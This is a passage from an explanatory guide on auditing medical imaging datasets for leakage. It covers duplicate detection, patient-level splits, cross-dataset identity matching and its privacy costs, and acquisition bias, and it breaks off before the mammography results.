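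The researchers have put about 526,000 of the hashes online. A team can hash its own scans and look for matches without sharing the scans. It should prepare the scans as the researchers did, because a different orientation or file conversion can change the hash. Even then, finding no match is weak evidence that a scan is new.

### Testing the methods on brain scans

Vangala and colleagues examined three public datasets of brain MRI scans. The main one was the Kaggle dataset known as Nickparvar, after its uploader. Another was SARTAJ, one of the three older datasets that the uploader had merged to create Nickparvar. The smallest, Navoneel, has 253 images and often serves as a second dataset for testing. As a control, the team used a set of children's chest X-rays in which it expected to find no duplicates.

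The team first tried a 64-bit difference hash with a distance limit of 5. It flagged 63% of the Nickparvar test images as copies of training images, but it also flagged 93% of the test images in the control, where no test file had the same checksum as a training file and no pair reached a correlation of 0.98. Without the control, an auditor might have reported that about 1,000 of the 1,600 brain images were duplicates.

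The argument is slightly circular, because the evidence that the control is clean comes partly from correlation, the method the team then chose. But another result supports that choice. The team compared Nickparvar with Cheng's (2015) *brain tumor dataset*, whose 3,064 scans all contain tumours. None of the 400 test images without tumours matched any of these scans, so about 1.2 million comparisons produced no false match. However, images from different sources may be easier to tell apart than two scans from one hospital.

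With a correlation threshold of 0.98, the team flagged 460 of the 1,600 Nickparvar test images, or 28.8%, as near-duplicates of training images. Checksums found none of them. In SARTAJ, 88 of the 394 test images were identical to a training file, and including the duplicates found by correlation raised the total to 259, almost two-thirds of the test set.

The datasets also overlapped. Of the 3,264 images in SARTAJ, 2,705 (82.9%) were also in Nickparvar, and nearly all of these were identical files. This is expected, since Nickparvar's description lists SARTAJ as a source. But a team that trains on all of Nickparvar and uses SARTAJ as an external test is mostly testing on its training images. Nearly half of the images in Navoneel were also in Nickparvar. After removing the overlap, Vangala and colleagues had 559 usable images from SARTAJ and 130 from Navoneel.

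### Why removing the copies hardly changed the scores

The team trained nine kinds of neural network on the Nickparvar training set, three times each. It tested them on all 1,600 test images and again on the 1,140 left after removing the duplicates. Balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher on average without the duplicates, though one might expect it to be lower.

| Network | All test images | Duplicates removed |
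|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 |
| Small network designed by hand | 0.589 | 0.622 |

The best networks could gain little from the copies, since a network that gets 95% of unfamiliar images right would gain only about 1.4 points by remembering all 460. The weaker networks are therefore more informative. The small network had a balanced accuracy of 0.622 without the copies. Remembering them all would have raised this to about 0.73, but its score with the copies was 0.589.

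Vangala and colleagues suggest three explanations. The duplicated images may be no easier than the others, and perhaps harder, since the weakest networks did better without them. The networks may also not have memorised individual images, because they were trained for only 12 passes over the training set, with random crops, flips, rotations and changes in brightness. Finally, the shortcuts in this dataset may make the task so easy that memorising images doesn't improve results. The last explanation fits the best networks but not the small one, which got many images wrong and so had room to improve by memorising them.

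To test whether the duplicated images were harder than the others, the team used two models that had never been trained on these datasets and so could not have memorised them. BiomedCLIP was 3.5 points more accurate on the duplicated images than on the others, but CLIP was 10.1 points less accurate on them, so the team drew no conclusion.

The team also made heat maps that estimate which parts of each image influenced the prediction. About 29% of the influence came from outside the brain for duplicated images and 28% for the rest. The team takes this as evidence against memorisation, arguing that a network that has memorised an image does not need to use the anatomy. This argument seems weak to me in principle, because a network could just as well recognise a memorised scan by the shape of the brain.

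None of these tests distinguishes among the three explanations. Retraining the networks without the duplicates would have helped, but the team removed images only from the test set. The experiment does show that a dataset can contain many duplicates without any visible effect on the score. An unchanged score after removing them therefore does not prove that the dataset is sound, particularly because the remaining test images can still share patients and sources with the training set.

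Balanced accuracy was on average 0.030 lower on the 559 SARTAJ images that were not in Nickparvar than on the original test set, although ResNet-18 did better on the SARTAJ images. Nickparvar's uploader had warned that SARTAJ's glioma images were in the wrong categories, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors.

### A second count for the same test set

Asare's audit of the Nickparvar dataset found near-duplicates in the training folder for 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%), compared with 460 in the audit by Vangala and colleagues. Both audits had 400 test images in each class and probably used the same ones, but their descriptions of the dataset leave some doubt. Asare used a 2026 release with 5,616 training images. Vangala and colleagues give a total of 7,023 images, as does *brain tumour MRI scan*, a copy on Hugging Face, but they also describe a split of 5,600 training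 and 1,600 test images, which adds up to 7,200. They may have used a newer release and quoted the total from an older one.

The audits defined duplicates differently, which is a more likely reason for the difference of 109 than the 16 extra training images. Asare used a 64-bit perceptual hash to find pairs with a distance of 6 or less, then kept those whose 56-by-56-pixel thumbnails had a correlation of at least 0.95. Vangala and colleagues compared every test image with every training image and required a correlation of 0.98.

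| Rule for a duplicate | Brain test images flagged (of 1,600) | Control images flagged (of 624) |
|---|---|---|
| Same file checksum | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of at least 0.995 | 432 | 0 |
| Correlation of at least 0.98 | 460 | 0 |
| Hash distance of 6 or less and correlation of at least 0.95 (Asare) | 569 | No control |
| Difference hash distance of 5 or less | About 1,000 | About 580 |

Asare's lower correlation threshold can admit more altered copies, but also more pairs of different slices that look alike. The hash step has the opposite effect because it discards any pair with a larger hash distance before the correlation is calculated. Neither count is simply correct, and readers can learn very little from a duplicate rate reported without the rule used to identify duplicates.

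The hash alone produced 8,922 candidate pairs in the whole dataset, and only 5,786 of them passed the correlation test in the second step. One in twenty candidates had a correlation of about 0.7 or lower, which is far too low for a copy.

False matches do more damage when an auditor joins pairs into groups. Suppose the limit is 6 and image B is at a distance of 5 from both A and C. A program that joins every matching pair puts all three in one group, even if A and C are 10 apart and come from different people. C may then match D, extending the chain. In a trial run that relied on the hash alone, Asare found that such chains had joined 1,500 training images into a single group. A group has to stay on one side of a split, so only 180 images were left for validation. After Asare checked each pair by correlation and also grouped images by patient where possible, the largest group had 64 images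 and the validation set had 1,093.

Asare's networks were 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on the 773 test images that had neither a verified duplicate nor a known patient in the training folder than on the full test set of 1,600. One network, EfficientNetV2-M, made 71 errors on the full set, about 67 of them on those 773 images and only about four on the other 827.

Memorisation could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in difficulty. The 827 images included nearly all those from Cheng's release. Every network was at least 98% accurate on images from that release, but 78% to 87% accurate on images from SARTAJ. Most errors involved gliomas, so plain accuracy would fall if the smaller set had a larger share of gliomas. Vangala and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which avoids that problem, and they did not remove images with shared patients. The two results are therefore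 compatible, and neither isolates the effect of duplicates.

### Searching beyond the dataset

A dataset with no internal duplicates can still contain copies of images from elsewhere. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) contains 5,941 brain scans, reportedly from a hospital in Bangladesh. Its description calls it "leakage-free" because its creators removed duplicates using checksums and perceptual hashes and confirmed that its training, validation and test sets shared no images.

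Asare wanted to use the July 2026 version of *BDNeuro-MRI* as an external test and first compared it with the Kaggle dataset. Of its 5,941 images, 4,266 (71.8%) were near-duplicates of Kaggle images. The creators' claim about their own three sets may well be true, but it doesn't cover other datasets. They repeat the claim for the September version, which has the same number of images. A match can't show which dataset had an image first, so the next step would be to ask the creators.

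With the overlapping images removed, the external test showed differences between the six networks, which had scored within about one point of each other on the Kaggle test set. Their accuracy on the 1,675 remaining images ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and the network with the best validation score had the lowest accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold

No single threshold suits every dataset, so it is best to try several and see how the number of flagged images changes. Vangala and colleagues tried correlations from 0.90 to 0.995. They also recorded each test image's highest correlation with any training image. The median was 0.919 for the brain scans and 0.900 for the control set of clean chest X-rays, so a threshold of 0.90 would have flagged about half of the control set. Only the brain scans had a second cluster of values close to 1. Between 0.98 and 0.995, the number flagged fell only from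 460 to 432, which suggests that most of the flagged images were real copies. If the number keeps falling steeply as the threshold rises, there is no clear gap between copies and lookalikes, and the auditor has to rely more on inspection.

A clean control shows how often a method wrongly matches images of different people. It should resemble the dataset as closely as possible, so chest X-rays are not ideal for brain scans. A team could instead take one slice from each of the 233 patients in Cheng's release, which gives 27,028 pairs of brain images from different people. Any match among these pairs is probably false.

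Another useful check is to compress, resize and crop 100 of the team's images and count how many of these copies the method finds. Vangala and colleagues describe an error that such a test might catch. Cheng's files store the pixels column by column, and a program that reads them row by row swaps the image's two axes. When the researchers made this error, they found no matches, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the datasets did not overlap.

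The auditor should then inspect pairs on both sides of the threshold, especially those close to it. The most similar pairs are nearly always real copies, so inspecting only those makes the method look more accurate than it is. If a random sample of 100 flagged pairs contains no false matches, the rate of false matches among all flagged pairs is probably below 3%. Inspecting pairs just below the threshold can reveal duplicates the method missed, like the 974 missed in the German study.

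If some pairs remain doubtful, a team can repeat its analysis with a different rule for excluding duplicates. Asare also tested the networks on a smaller external set that left out every image with a matching hash, whether or not the correlation confirmed it. Accuracy fell by a further 0.3 to 0.9 points, but the conclusions stayed the same, so they did not depend on the doubtful pairs.

### Deleting or grouping duplicates

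Deleting extra copies makes sense for exact duplicates with the same label, because they add no information. The auditor should keep the copy with the best documentation, such as a patient number. If an image is in both the training set and an established test set, deleting it from the training set keeps test results comparable with earlier work. If the model has already been trained, the team can only remove the image from the test set.

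Grouping near-duplicates is safer than deleting them. The team keeps all the images, gives each group a number, and makes sure that no group is split between training and test data. A false match then does little harm, as long as it doesn't start a long chain of matches. Suppose an auditor finds 500 separate pairs, 25 of which wrongly match images of different scans. Deleting one image from each pair would lose 25 images unnecessarily, while grouping would keep them all. Grouping also preserves useful variety, such as two reconstructions of the same scan. A team can therefore use a looser threshold for grouping than for deleting, but it should check the largest groups for chaining.

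Duplicates with different labels need separate treatment. Asare found ten verified pairs like this in the Kaggle dataset. If the two images in a pair are the same, at least one label must be wrong, and deleting a copy at random could keep the one with the wrong label. The team should set such pairs aside until someone has checked the diagnosis.

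## Keeping each patient on one side of the split

Removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that the test patients are new to the model. An MRI scan of one brain produces many slices, and some patients come back for another scan months later. These are different images, so a duplicate detector should not flag them. But they show the same skull and brain folds, often the same tumour, and they usually have the same label. If a model learns which label goes with one patient's anatomy, it can label that patient's other images correctly without learning much about the disease, but this doesn't help it with new patients.

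The remedy is a patient-level split, which keeps all of a patient's images on one side.

### An experiment with random labels

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers took scans of 200 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, from OASIS, a public collection of brain MRI. They replaced the diagnoses with random labels, so nothing about the disease could help a model predict the labels. They then trained three neural networks on eight slices from each scan.

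When the researchers split the data by person, the networks labelled 49% to 53% of the test slices correctly, about the same as guessing. When they split the slices at random instead, accuracy rose above 93% for every network. The only useful link between a test slice and its label was that other slices of the same person had that label in the training data, so the networks must have recognised the people, or at least something particular to each person's scan.

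With the real diagnoses, the networks were 66% to 69% accurate on new people and 94% to 99% accurate when slices from the same people were in both the training and test sets. An earlier study by Hon and Khan had split the slices of these 200 people at random and reported 96%. For early Parkinson's disease, using scans of another 200 people, the networks did no better than guessing on new people but were 94% to 96% accurate when the slices were split at random. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks fitted the training images much too closely, and that correcting this might have narrowed the gap.

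Readers often can't tell which kind of split a study used. The systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it covered divided scans into slices or patches, and that few of the studies using neural networks on these pieces reported a split by person. Trying to replicate a study's results can provide a clue. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to reproduce accuracies of more than 99%, which came much closer when the data were split by slice than by person. The best result was still only 90%, so a slice-level split does not fully explain the original scores.

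### How often a random split separates a patient's images

Cheng's brain-tumour dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, an average of about 13 each. If a team puts a random 80% of the slices in the training set and the rest in the test set, a test slice from a patient with 13 slices will have, on average, nearly ten of that patient's other 12 slices in the training set. Each of the 12 has about a 20% chance of being in the test set instead, so the chance that none is in the training set is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Even for a patient with only three slices, the chance that neither of the other two is in the training set is just 4%.

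Real splits roughly match this calculation. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, report that randomly dividing these slices into five parts left 224 of the 233 patients with slices in more than one part. In the Kaggle dataset that includes some of Cheng's images, Vangala and colleagues found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace to his release came from patients who also had images in the training set.

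### Choosing what to group

The patient is normally the right unit to split by, even if the labels describe something smaller. One person can contribute images of both eyes, several photographs of one mole, or several tissue slides from one tumour. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) grouped teeth by patient because many patients in its dental X-rays contributed more than one tooth. Grouping by tooth would have kept repeated images of a tooth together, but could have put the same patient's neighbouring tooth in the other set.

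Blood-cell images from one patient can share staining and other details of how the laboratory prepared and photographed them, even though each image shows a different cell. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that patient overlap may partly explain why later studies reported near-perfect scores on the leukaemia dataset C-NMC 2019, when the original competition entries had scored only modestly.

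If a dataset contains scans from several visits, a team might train on the earlier visits and test on the later ones. As *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out, the same patients can then appear in both sets. Such a split could be a fair test of a tool meant to monitor patients whose earlier scans it was trained on, but it doesn't estimate performance on new patients.

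The amount of inflation varies with the kind of image. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured it for ODIR-5K, a dataset with photographs of the backs of both eyes. They set aside 500 test patients, then moved the left-eye photographs of 362 of them into one model's training set, replacing as many left-eye photographs from other patients. They tested this model on the same 362 patients' right eyes and compared it with a model trained on neither eye. They repeated the experiment three times with different selections of patients.

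Training a model on images of patients' left eyes raised its mean AUC across eight diagnostic categories by 0.012 on the same patients' right eyes, compared with a model trained without those left eyes. The advantage disappeared on eyes from the other 138 patients, who were in neither model's training data. The increase was similar in all three runs, but it was not statistically significant in the one run that the researchers tested.

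This is far less than the inflation in the Alzheimer's experiment. One likely reason is that recognising a patient from one eye doesn't always reveal the diagnosis of the other. Averaged over the seven disease categories in ODIR-5K, 44% of patients with a disease had it in only one eye, whereas all slices of one brain had the same label. A test image of an eye also has only one related image that could be in the training set, while a brain slice can have a dozen.

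### Recovering patient numbers

If a download has no separate list of patient numbers, the auditor can look for them in folder names, file names, header fields and any accompanying spreadsheet. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of tumour data, includes them in its file names. In the code TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1, BH is the hospital or other site that supplied the tissue, A0BS is the patient and DX1 is the slide. A popular spreadsheet for ODIR-5K lists each eye in its own row, which encourages teams to split by row, but every row includes the patient number.

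If a copy of a dataset has lost its patient numbers, the auditor can restore them by matching its images with those in the original release. Cheng's release stores the patient number inside each image file and includes a separate file that assigns the images to five patient-level groups.

When none of the original datasets has patient numbers, a team can group nearly identical images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) did this for sources without patient identifiers and split the others by patient. The researchers note that two dissimilar images of one patient can still land on different sides, so they also ran an analysis without the test images that most resembled a training image. This extra check is sensible, but it can miss a patient's chest X-ray from years earlier if that X-ray resembles the test image no more than other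 patients' X-rays do. A team using this method should describe its split as grouped by image similarity, not as patient-level.

When a team combines datasets, two hospitals may each have a "patient 001", and a program would treat them as one person. Adding the dataset's name to each patient number prevents this. The reverse mistake, in which one person has two numbers, is harder to detect.

### Making the split and checking it

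A program should assign patients, not images, to the training, validation and test sets. Scikit-learn, a common Python library, has functions for this, including one that also tries to keep the share of each diagnosis similar across the sets. For Cheng's dataset, a test set with a fifth of the patients has about 47 people, but it won't contain exactly a fifth of the images because patients have different numbers of slices.

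A random split may put nearly all patients with a rare diagnosis on one side. Ullah and colleagues gave priority to rare diseases when dividing their patients, but only 16 of the 500 test patients had hypertensive retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood pressure. Recognising one more of these patients raises a model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, by about six percentage points. A team with so few patients may do better with cross-validation, which divides the patients into groups called folds. With five folds, the team tests on each in turn after training on the other four.

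The split has to come before any step that makes new images. If a team first creates rotated and cropped versions of each slice and then splits them, versions of one slice can end up on both sides. The validation set also needs patients who appear in no other set. Otherwise, the team may choose the version of the model that best recognizes patients from the training set.

The final check is to list the patient numbers in each set and count those that appear in more than one. The overlap between training and test data is:

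patients in both sets ÷ patients in the test set

No patient in the test set should also appear in the training set. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, measured this overlap in datasets used to train and test models that answer questions about tissue slides. In one benchmark, WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients were also in the training set. Comparing the file names in the two sets could have revealed the overlap.

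A team also needs to compare its test set with any other data the model has learned from. For example, every patient in the test set of the WSI-VQA benchmark also appears in the WSI-Bench training set, so WSI-VQA is not an external test for a model trained on WSI-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a published model on a third benchmark, which included both patients from its training data and new ones. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for patients from the training data, across two selections of cancers and two types of question. The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests, because one selection of cancers includes the other. The largest gap, for questions about microscopic detail, compares 78 questions about patients from the training data with only 14 about new ones, and one more correct answer among the 14 would have almost eliminated it.

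A model can still use shortcuts tied to the hospital even when the training and test sets share no patients. In WSI-VQA, no patient appears in both sets, but every hospital or other source site in the test set also supplied tissue for training.

### Matched splits of the brain-tumour data

Comparing two papers that used different splits isn't enough to estimate how much patient overlap matters, because their test sets may differ in size or difficulty. Li and Oluwadare compared two ways of splitting the same dataset, Cheng's. They used its original five folds, which keep each patient's slices together, and made five new folds by dividing the slices at random. Each new fold had the same number of slices of each of the three tumour types as its original counterpart. They trained four common neural networks on both versions with the same settings, and every slice served as a test image once in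 each version.

A search for duplicates before training found no two identical images, and no pair of slices from different patients that were compared in detail had a correlation of 0.95 or more. These results alone would have given an auditor no reason to distrust a random split.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by slice | Difference | Calibration error, by patient | Calibration error, by slice |
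|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

Patient overlap raised balanced accuracy by only 0.032 to 0.046 because there was little room for improvement. But ResNet50's errors fell by nearly three-quarters, from 164 mislabelled slices under the patient-level split to 45 under the slice-level split. The Alzheimer's networks were much worse at diagnosing new patients, so recognising people could raise their accuracy more.

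Overlap also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and for ResNet50 it fell from about 3 percentage points to 0.3 with overlap. A hospital that relied on the lower figure could trust the model's probabilities for new patients too much.

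Li and Oluwadare's experiment is good evidence that overlap inflates scores on this dataset, but not that it changes how models rank. DenseNet121 came first under the patient-level split and ResNet50 under the slice-level split, but the differences between the two networks were small enough to be due to chance. Li and Oluwadare retrained both on three new pairs of splits, and twice more on the original splits with different random starts. The reversal never happened again, while the advantage from overlap persisted, ranging from 0.031 to 0.047.

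They calculated the uncertainty of their results by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, keeping all of each patient's slices together. This matters because 13 slices of one brain provide much less independent evidence than 13 patients, so a test set of 600 slices from 47 people is, for many purposes, closer to a sample of 47 than 600.

### Testing whether the networks recognise patients

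Even with matched folds, the two versions trained and tested the networks on different combinations of slices. Li and Oluwadare therefore ran another experiment with fixed test slices. To the training data, they added either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices from different patients with the same tumour types. If training on a patient's other slices helps, the networks should do better when the added slices come from the test patients.

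They tried this with ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on two of the five folds. With slices from all eligible test patients added, ResNet50's balanced accuracy was 0.059 higher than with slices from other people in one fold, but only 0.002 higher in the other. For DenseNet121, the differences were 0.045 and 0.019. Only the largest of the four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit did not grow steadily when slices from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the patients were added.

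The experiment could not show what the networks had recognised. Two slices from one patient share the shape of the head, the tumour's size and position, and the scanner's settings, and any of these could have helped. When the researchers hid the tumour in the test images, the networks still reached balanced accuracies of roughly 0.80 to 0.93. With only the tumour visible, they scored between 0.36 and 0.48, where guessing gives 0.33. The networks might have relied on the surroundings, but they had never trained on images with missing parts, so the unfamiliar format could also explain the low scores.

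The exact mechanism matters little to someone preparing a dataset, because a patient-level split removes all the clues that only one patient's images share. But the split depends on accurate patient IDs. Some of the IDs in Cheng's dataset start with MR and end in an unexplained letter. If IDs that differ only in the last letter belong to the same person, the dataset has 209 patients instead of 233, and 16 of them have slices in more than one of the original folds. Cheng advised treating the 233 as separate people, but the hospital records that could confirm this were unavailable. When Li and Oluwadare left out all 734 slices from the 16 doubtful cases, the difference for ResNet50 was 0.050, so uncertainty about the IDs doesn't undermine their main finding.

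### Finding people with several patient numbers

One person is more likely to have several patient numbers in a collection of datasets than in a single dataset. Some people join more than one study, and a collection may include two releases of the same data in which the organisers gave patients different numbers. A split by patient number would then treat one person's records as belonging to different people, and the overlap formula would give zero.

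In *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built HAPPEN, a system to look for such cases. They applied it to 95,129 brain MRI scans from 21 datasets, which together contained 40,218 patient numbers. All were T1-weighted scans, a standard type that shows anatomy clearly.

HAPPEN works in two stages. In the first, it turns every scan to the same orientation and finds identical ones by hashing their brightness values. In the second, a neural network converts each remaining scan into an embedding of 512 numbers. The researchers trained this network on repeated scans of the same people so that each person's scans would get similar embeddings. For each scan, the program finds the 500 most similar ones, discards those with the same patient number in the same dataset, and keeps any pair whose similarity is above a threshold.

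A reviewer then compares the two brains and answers yes, no or maybe. The answers did not always follow the similarity scores. For example, the reviewer accepted a pair scoring 0.956 but was unsure about one scoring 0.972.

The first stage found 1,316 groups of identical scans, 56% of which included more than one dataset. The second stage produced 9,802 pairs for review. The reviewer accepted 5,123 as probably the same person, rejected 4,458 and was uncertain about 221. Joining the accepted pairs gave 1,275 groups of patient records, 82% of which included more than one dataset. HAPPEN calls these near-duplicates, although they can include separate scans of one person as well as altered copies of one scan. The groups contained 2,570 patient IDs, so if each group is really one person, the collection has about 1,300 fewer people than patient IDs.

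Genetic data provided an independent test. In 54 pairs of records from different datasets, the DNA was nearly identical, and HAPPEN had put both records of every pair in the same group. With only 54 pairs, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 93%. The test also provides little evidence about false matches. One researcher reviewed the full set of pairs, far more than these 54, in four and a half hours, which is less than two seconds per pair, and the study doesn't report a second reviewer.

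Identical twins are particularly hard to tell apart because their brains and DNA are very similar. Treating twins as one person does little harm to a split, since it only puts them on the same side unnecessarily. Merging their medical records or reporting the number of groups as the number of participants would be a more serious mistake.

A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran HAPPEN on 22,386 of its own scans without retraining the network. It used a stricter similarity threshold and reviewed pairs more cautiously, accepting 303 of 3,323. The two teams' acceptance rates are therefore not comparable, but the trial showed that another institution could run the system. So far, HAPPEN works only with T1-weighted brain scans, and nobody has tested how surgery, lesions or severe brain shrinkage between scans affect its performance. Teams that use chest X-rays or skin photographs would need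 a different tool.

### The privacy cost of matching people

Patient numbers sometimes differ between datasets to protect privacy. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gives every approved research project its own random participant numbers. A program that matches scans of the same brain across two datasets can undo this protection. If one dataset gives a person's age and diagnosis and another gives their psychological test results, linking them reveals more about that person than either research team intended to release.

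Matching scans of the same person does not require a specially trained network. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) used standard software to align brain scans and remove everything except the brain, then compared the scans with simple similarity measures. They matched scans of the same people almost perfectly, even when the scans came from different scanners or the person's memory had declined between scans.

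Replacing scans with embeddings doesn't remove the privacy risk. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that had not been trained to identify people. With the most revealing networks, the closest match to a scan's embedding belonged to the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. Finding the right person among tens of thousands would be harder. Even so, a team that computes embeddings to search for repeated patients should protect the embeddings as carefully as the scans.

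Researchers disagree about how much danger this creates. Sharma and colleagues call it an underappreciated risk of re-identification. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish between matching two records and naming the person they belong to. On a scale from 1 to 5, their experts gave brain scans without the skull a 4 for the likelihood of distinguishing one person from others but only a 2 for re-identification, mainly because the public has no database of brain scans with names attached. They list removing duplicates among the legitimate uses of matching.

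This is reassuring about strangers but less so about people who already have access to named scans, such as hospital staff. Bajar and colleagues describe a patient scanned at two clinics. Someone with access to the first clinic's files could find that patient in data released by the second. The experts' ratings also assume that the brain has no visible abnormality and that the files contain no other identifying information. They therefore don't apply directly to scans of brain tumours, whose shape and position may make a patient easier to recognise.

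The simplest safeguard is to match people only when necessary. A team using a single dataset with reliable patient numbers can split by those numbers alone. A team that has to combine datasets should first check whether the terms of use allow matching. Some organisations can link records without comparing images. The US National Institute of Mental Health's data archive, for instance, gives each participant one identifier across its studies.

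Researchers can also limit who sees the data. Li and colleagues sent their software to Pennsylvania, so the scans never left the university and a local reviewer made the decisions. Sharma and colleagues ran their tests inside one authorised computer system, included only people whose scans the original studies had already linked, and did not try to identify anyone.

A team that finds the same person in two datasets needs only to give both sets of records the same group number to keep that person on one side of the split. It can report the number of matches in its paper and send the details privately to the organisations that hold the data, since a published list would let anyone with both datasets combine the matched records. Once the split is final, the team can delete the embeddings and review images, unless it must keep them for a later audit.

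## Testing whether the label can be read from how the image was made

The next check is for acquisition bias, because splitting the data by patient does not remove clues shared by many patients' images, such as a scanner's noise pattern or an image width common to all of one hospital's files.

### How the diagnosis becomes linked to the source

Someone who has just fallen may go to the emergency department's X-ray scanner, while someone with long-standing hip pain goes to a clinic's, so the scanner is a clue to whether the hip is fractured. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays and found that the scanner was the greatest source of variation between the images. They also recorded 19 facts about the patients and their care, such as the day of the week and whether the doctor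 had marked the order as a priority, and 15 of these were associated with fracture.

The view can also be a clue. In a bedside chest X-ray, the beam usually passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, whereas in most others it passes from back to front. Treatment also shows up in images. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image means that somebody has already diagnosed it. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), performance on two large public chest X-ray datasets fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

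Dataset makers may export the two classes with different software or crop only the suspicious images. Equipment also changes over time, so if a hospital supplies images of cancer patients from 2012 and healthy patients from 2018, a scanner upgrade in between is enough to separate the two groups.

The link between how an image was made and its label is strongest when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. Every difference between the sources, however trivial, then predicts the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek said this lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

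### Comparing labels with sites and equipment

The simplest test is to tabulate the number of cases of each diagnosis at each hospital. An auditor can make similar tables for the scanner, view, year, file format and older source dataset, counting patients rather than images where possible. An empty cell is the worst sign because if one hospital supplied no healthy patients, for example, the auditor can't use the data to separate that hospital's effect on the image from the effect of the disease.

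The label file of CMMD, the Chinese mammography dataset, gives this table for its two parts:

| Part of CMMD | Benign breasts | Malignant breasts | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 544 | 563 | 50.9% |
| Second | 12 | 753 | 98.4% |
| Both | 556 | 1,316 | 70.3% |

To see how much the part alone reveals, suppose a program calls every breast in the second part malignant and every breast in the first part benign. It is right about 753 of the 1,316 malignant breasts, or 57.2%, and wrong about 12 of the 556 benign ones, or 2.2%. For a feature with only two values, the AUC is:

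AUC = (1 + 0.572 − 0.022) / 2 = 0.775

The formula comes from comparing random pairs of one malignant and one benign breast. In 56.0% of pairs, the malignant breast is in the second part and the benign one in the first, so the program ranks them correctly. In 43.1%, both are in the same part, which is a tie and counts as half. Adding 56.0% to half of 43.1% gives 77.5%. The program's balanced accuracy is also 77.5%, because the two measures are equal for a yes-or-no feature.

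An auditor can also start from the images. *Towards Precision Medicine in Sinonasal Tumors* describes MRI scans from two Italian hospitals, Varese and Como. The researchers used a program to group the scans by appearance, then checked whether the groups matched the hospitals or the tumour types. In one kind of scan, made after an injection of contrast dye, some groups differed significantly in their mix of hospitals, but in another kind none did. A team can use a result like this to decide which kind of scan needs closer attention, although the test can miss differences between two hospitals with few patients.

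### Training classifiers without anatomy

A table works well for one feature with a few values. File dimensions may have thousands of combinations, so it is easier to train a simple classifier and see whether it can predict the label from them. Toufah and colleagues used a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees, and they kept its default settings. They argue that tuning it would have invited the objection that they had optimised the test to make datasets fail.

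They gave the classifier different information in separate tests:

| Input | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Width and height, with the number of pixels and the aspect ratio calculated from them | Different scanners, cropping or export settings for different diagnoses |
| Four measures of global texture, after resizing every image to the same dimensions | Differences in sharpness, contrast or compression that remain after resizing |
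| Name of the sub-collection | Parts of the dataset with different shares of sick patients |
| Serial number in the patient identifier | Records sorted by diagnosis |

The width and height test needs only the image headers, not the pixels. Reading the headers of about 10,000 mammography files in cloud storage took the team four minutes, and training the classifier on about 2,000 images takes seconds. An earlier, similar test on the Kaggle brain-tumour images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.959.

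The texture measures are deliberately crude. Two measure how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which is roughly sharpness. The third is the standard deviation of brightness, and the fourth is the difference in brightness between nearly the darkest and nearly the brightest pixels. None of them can locate a tumour, but dense breast tissue appears bright on a mammogram and is associated with cancer, so a texture score slightly above 0.5 may reflect real biology.

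All these tests need a patient-level split, because one patient's files may share an unusual size.

### Six mammography datasets

Toufah and colleagues applied the tests to six datasets, though not every test to every dataset. These are the main results:

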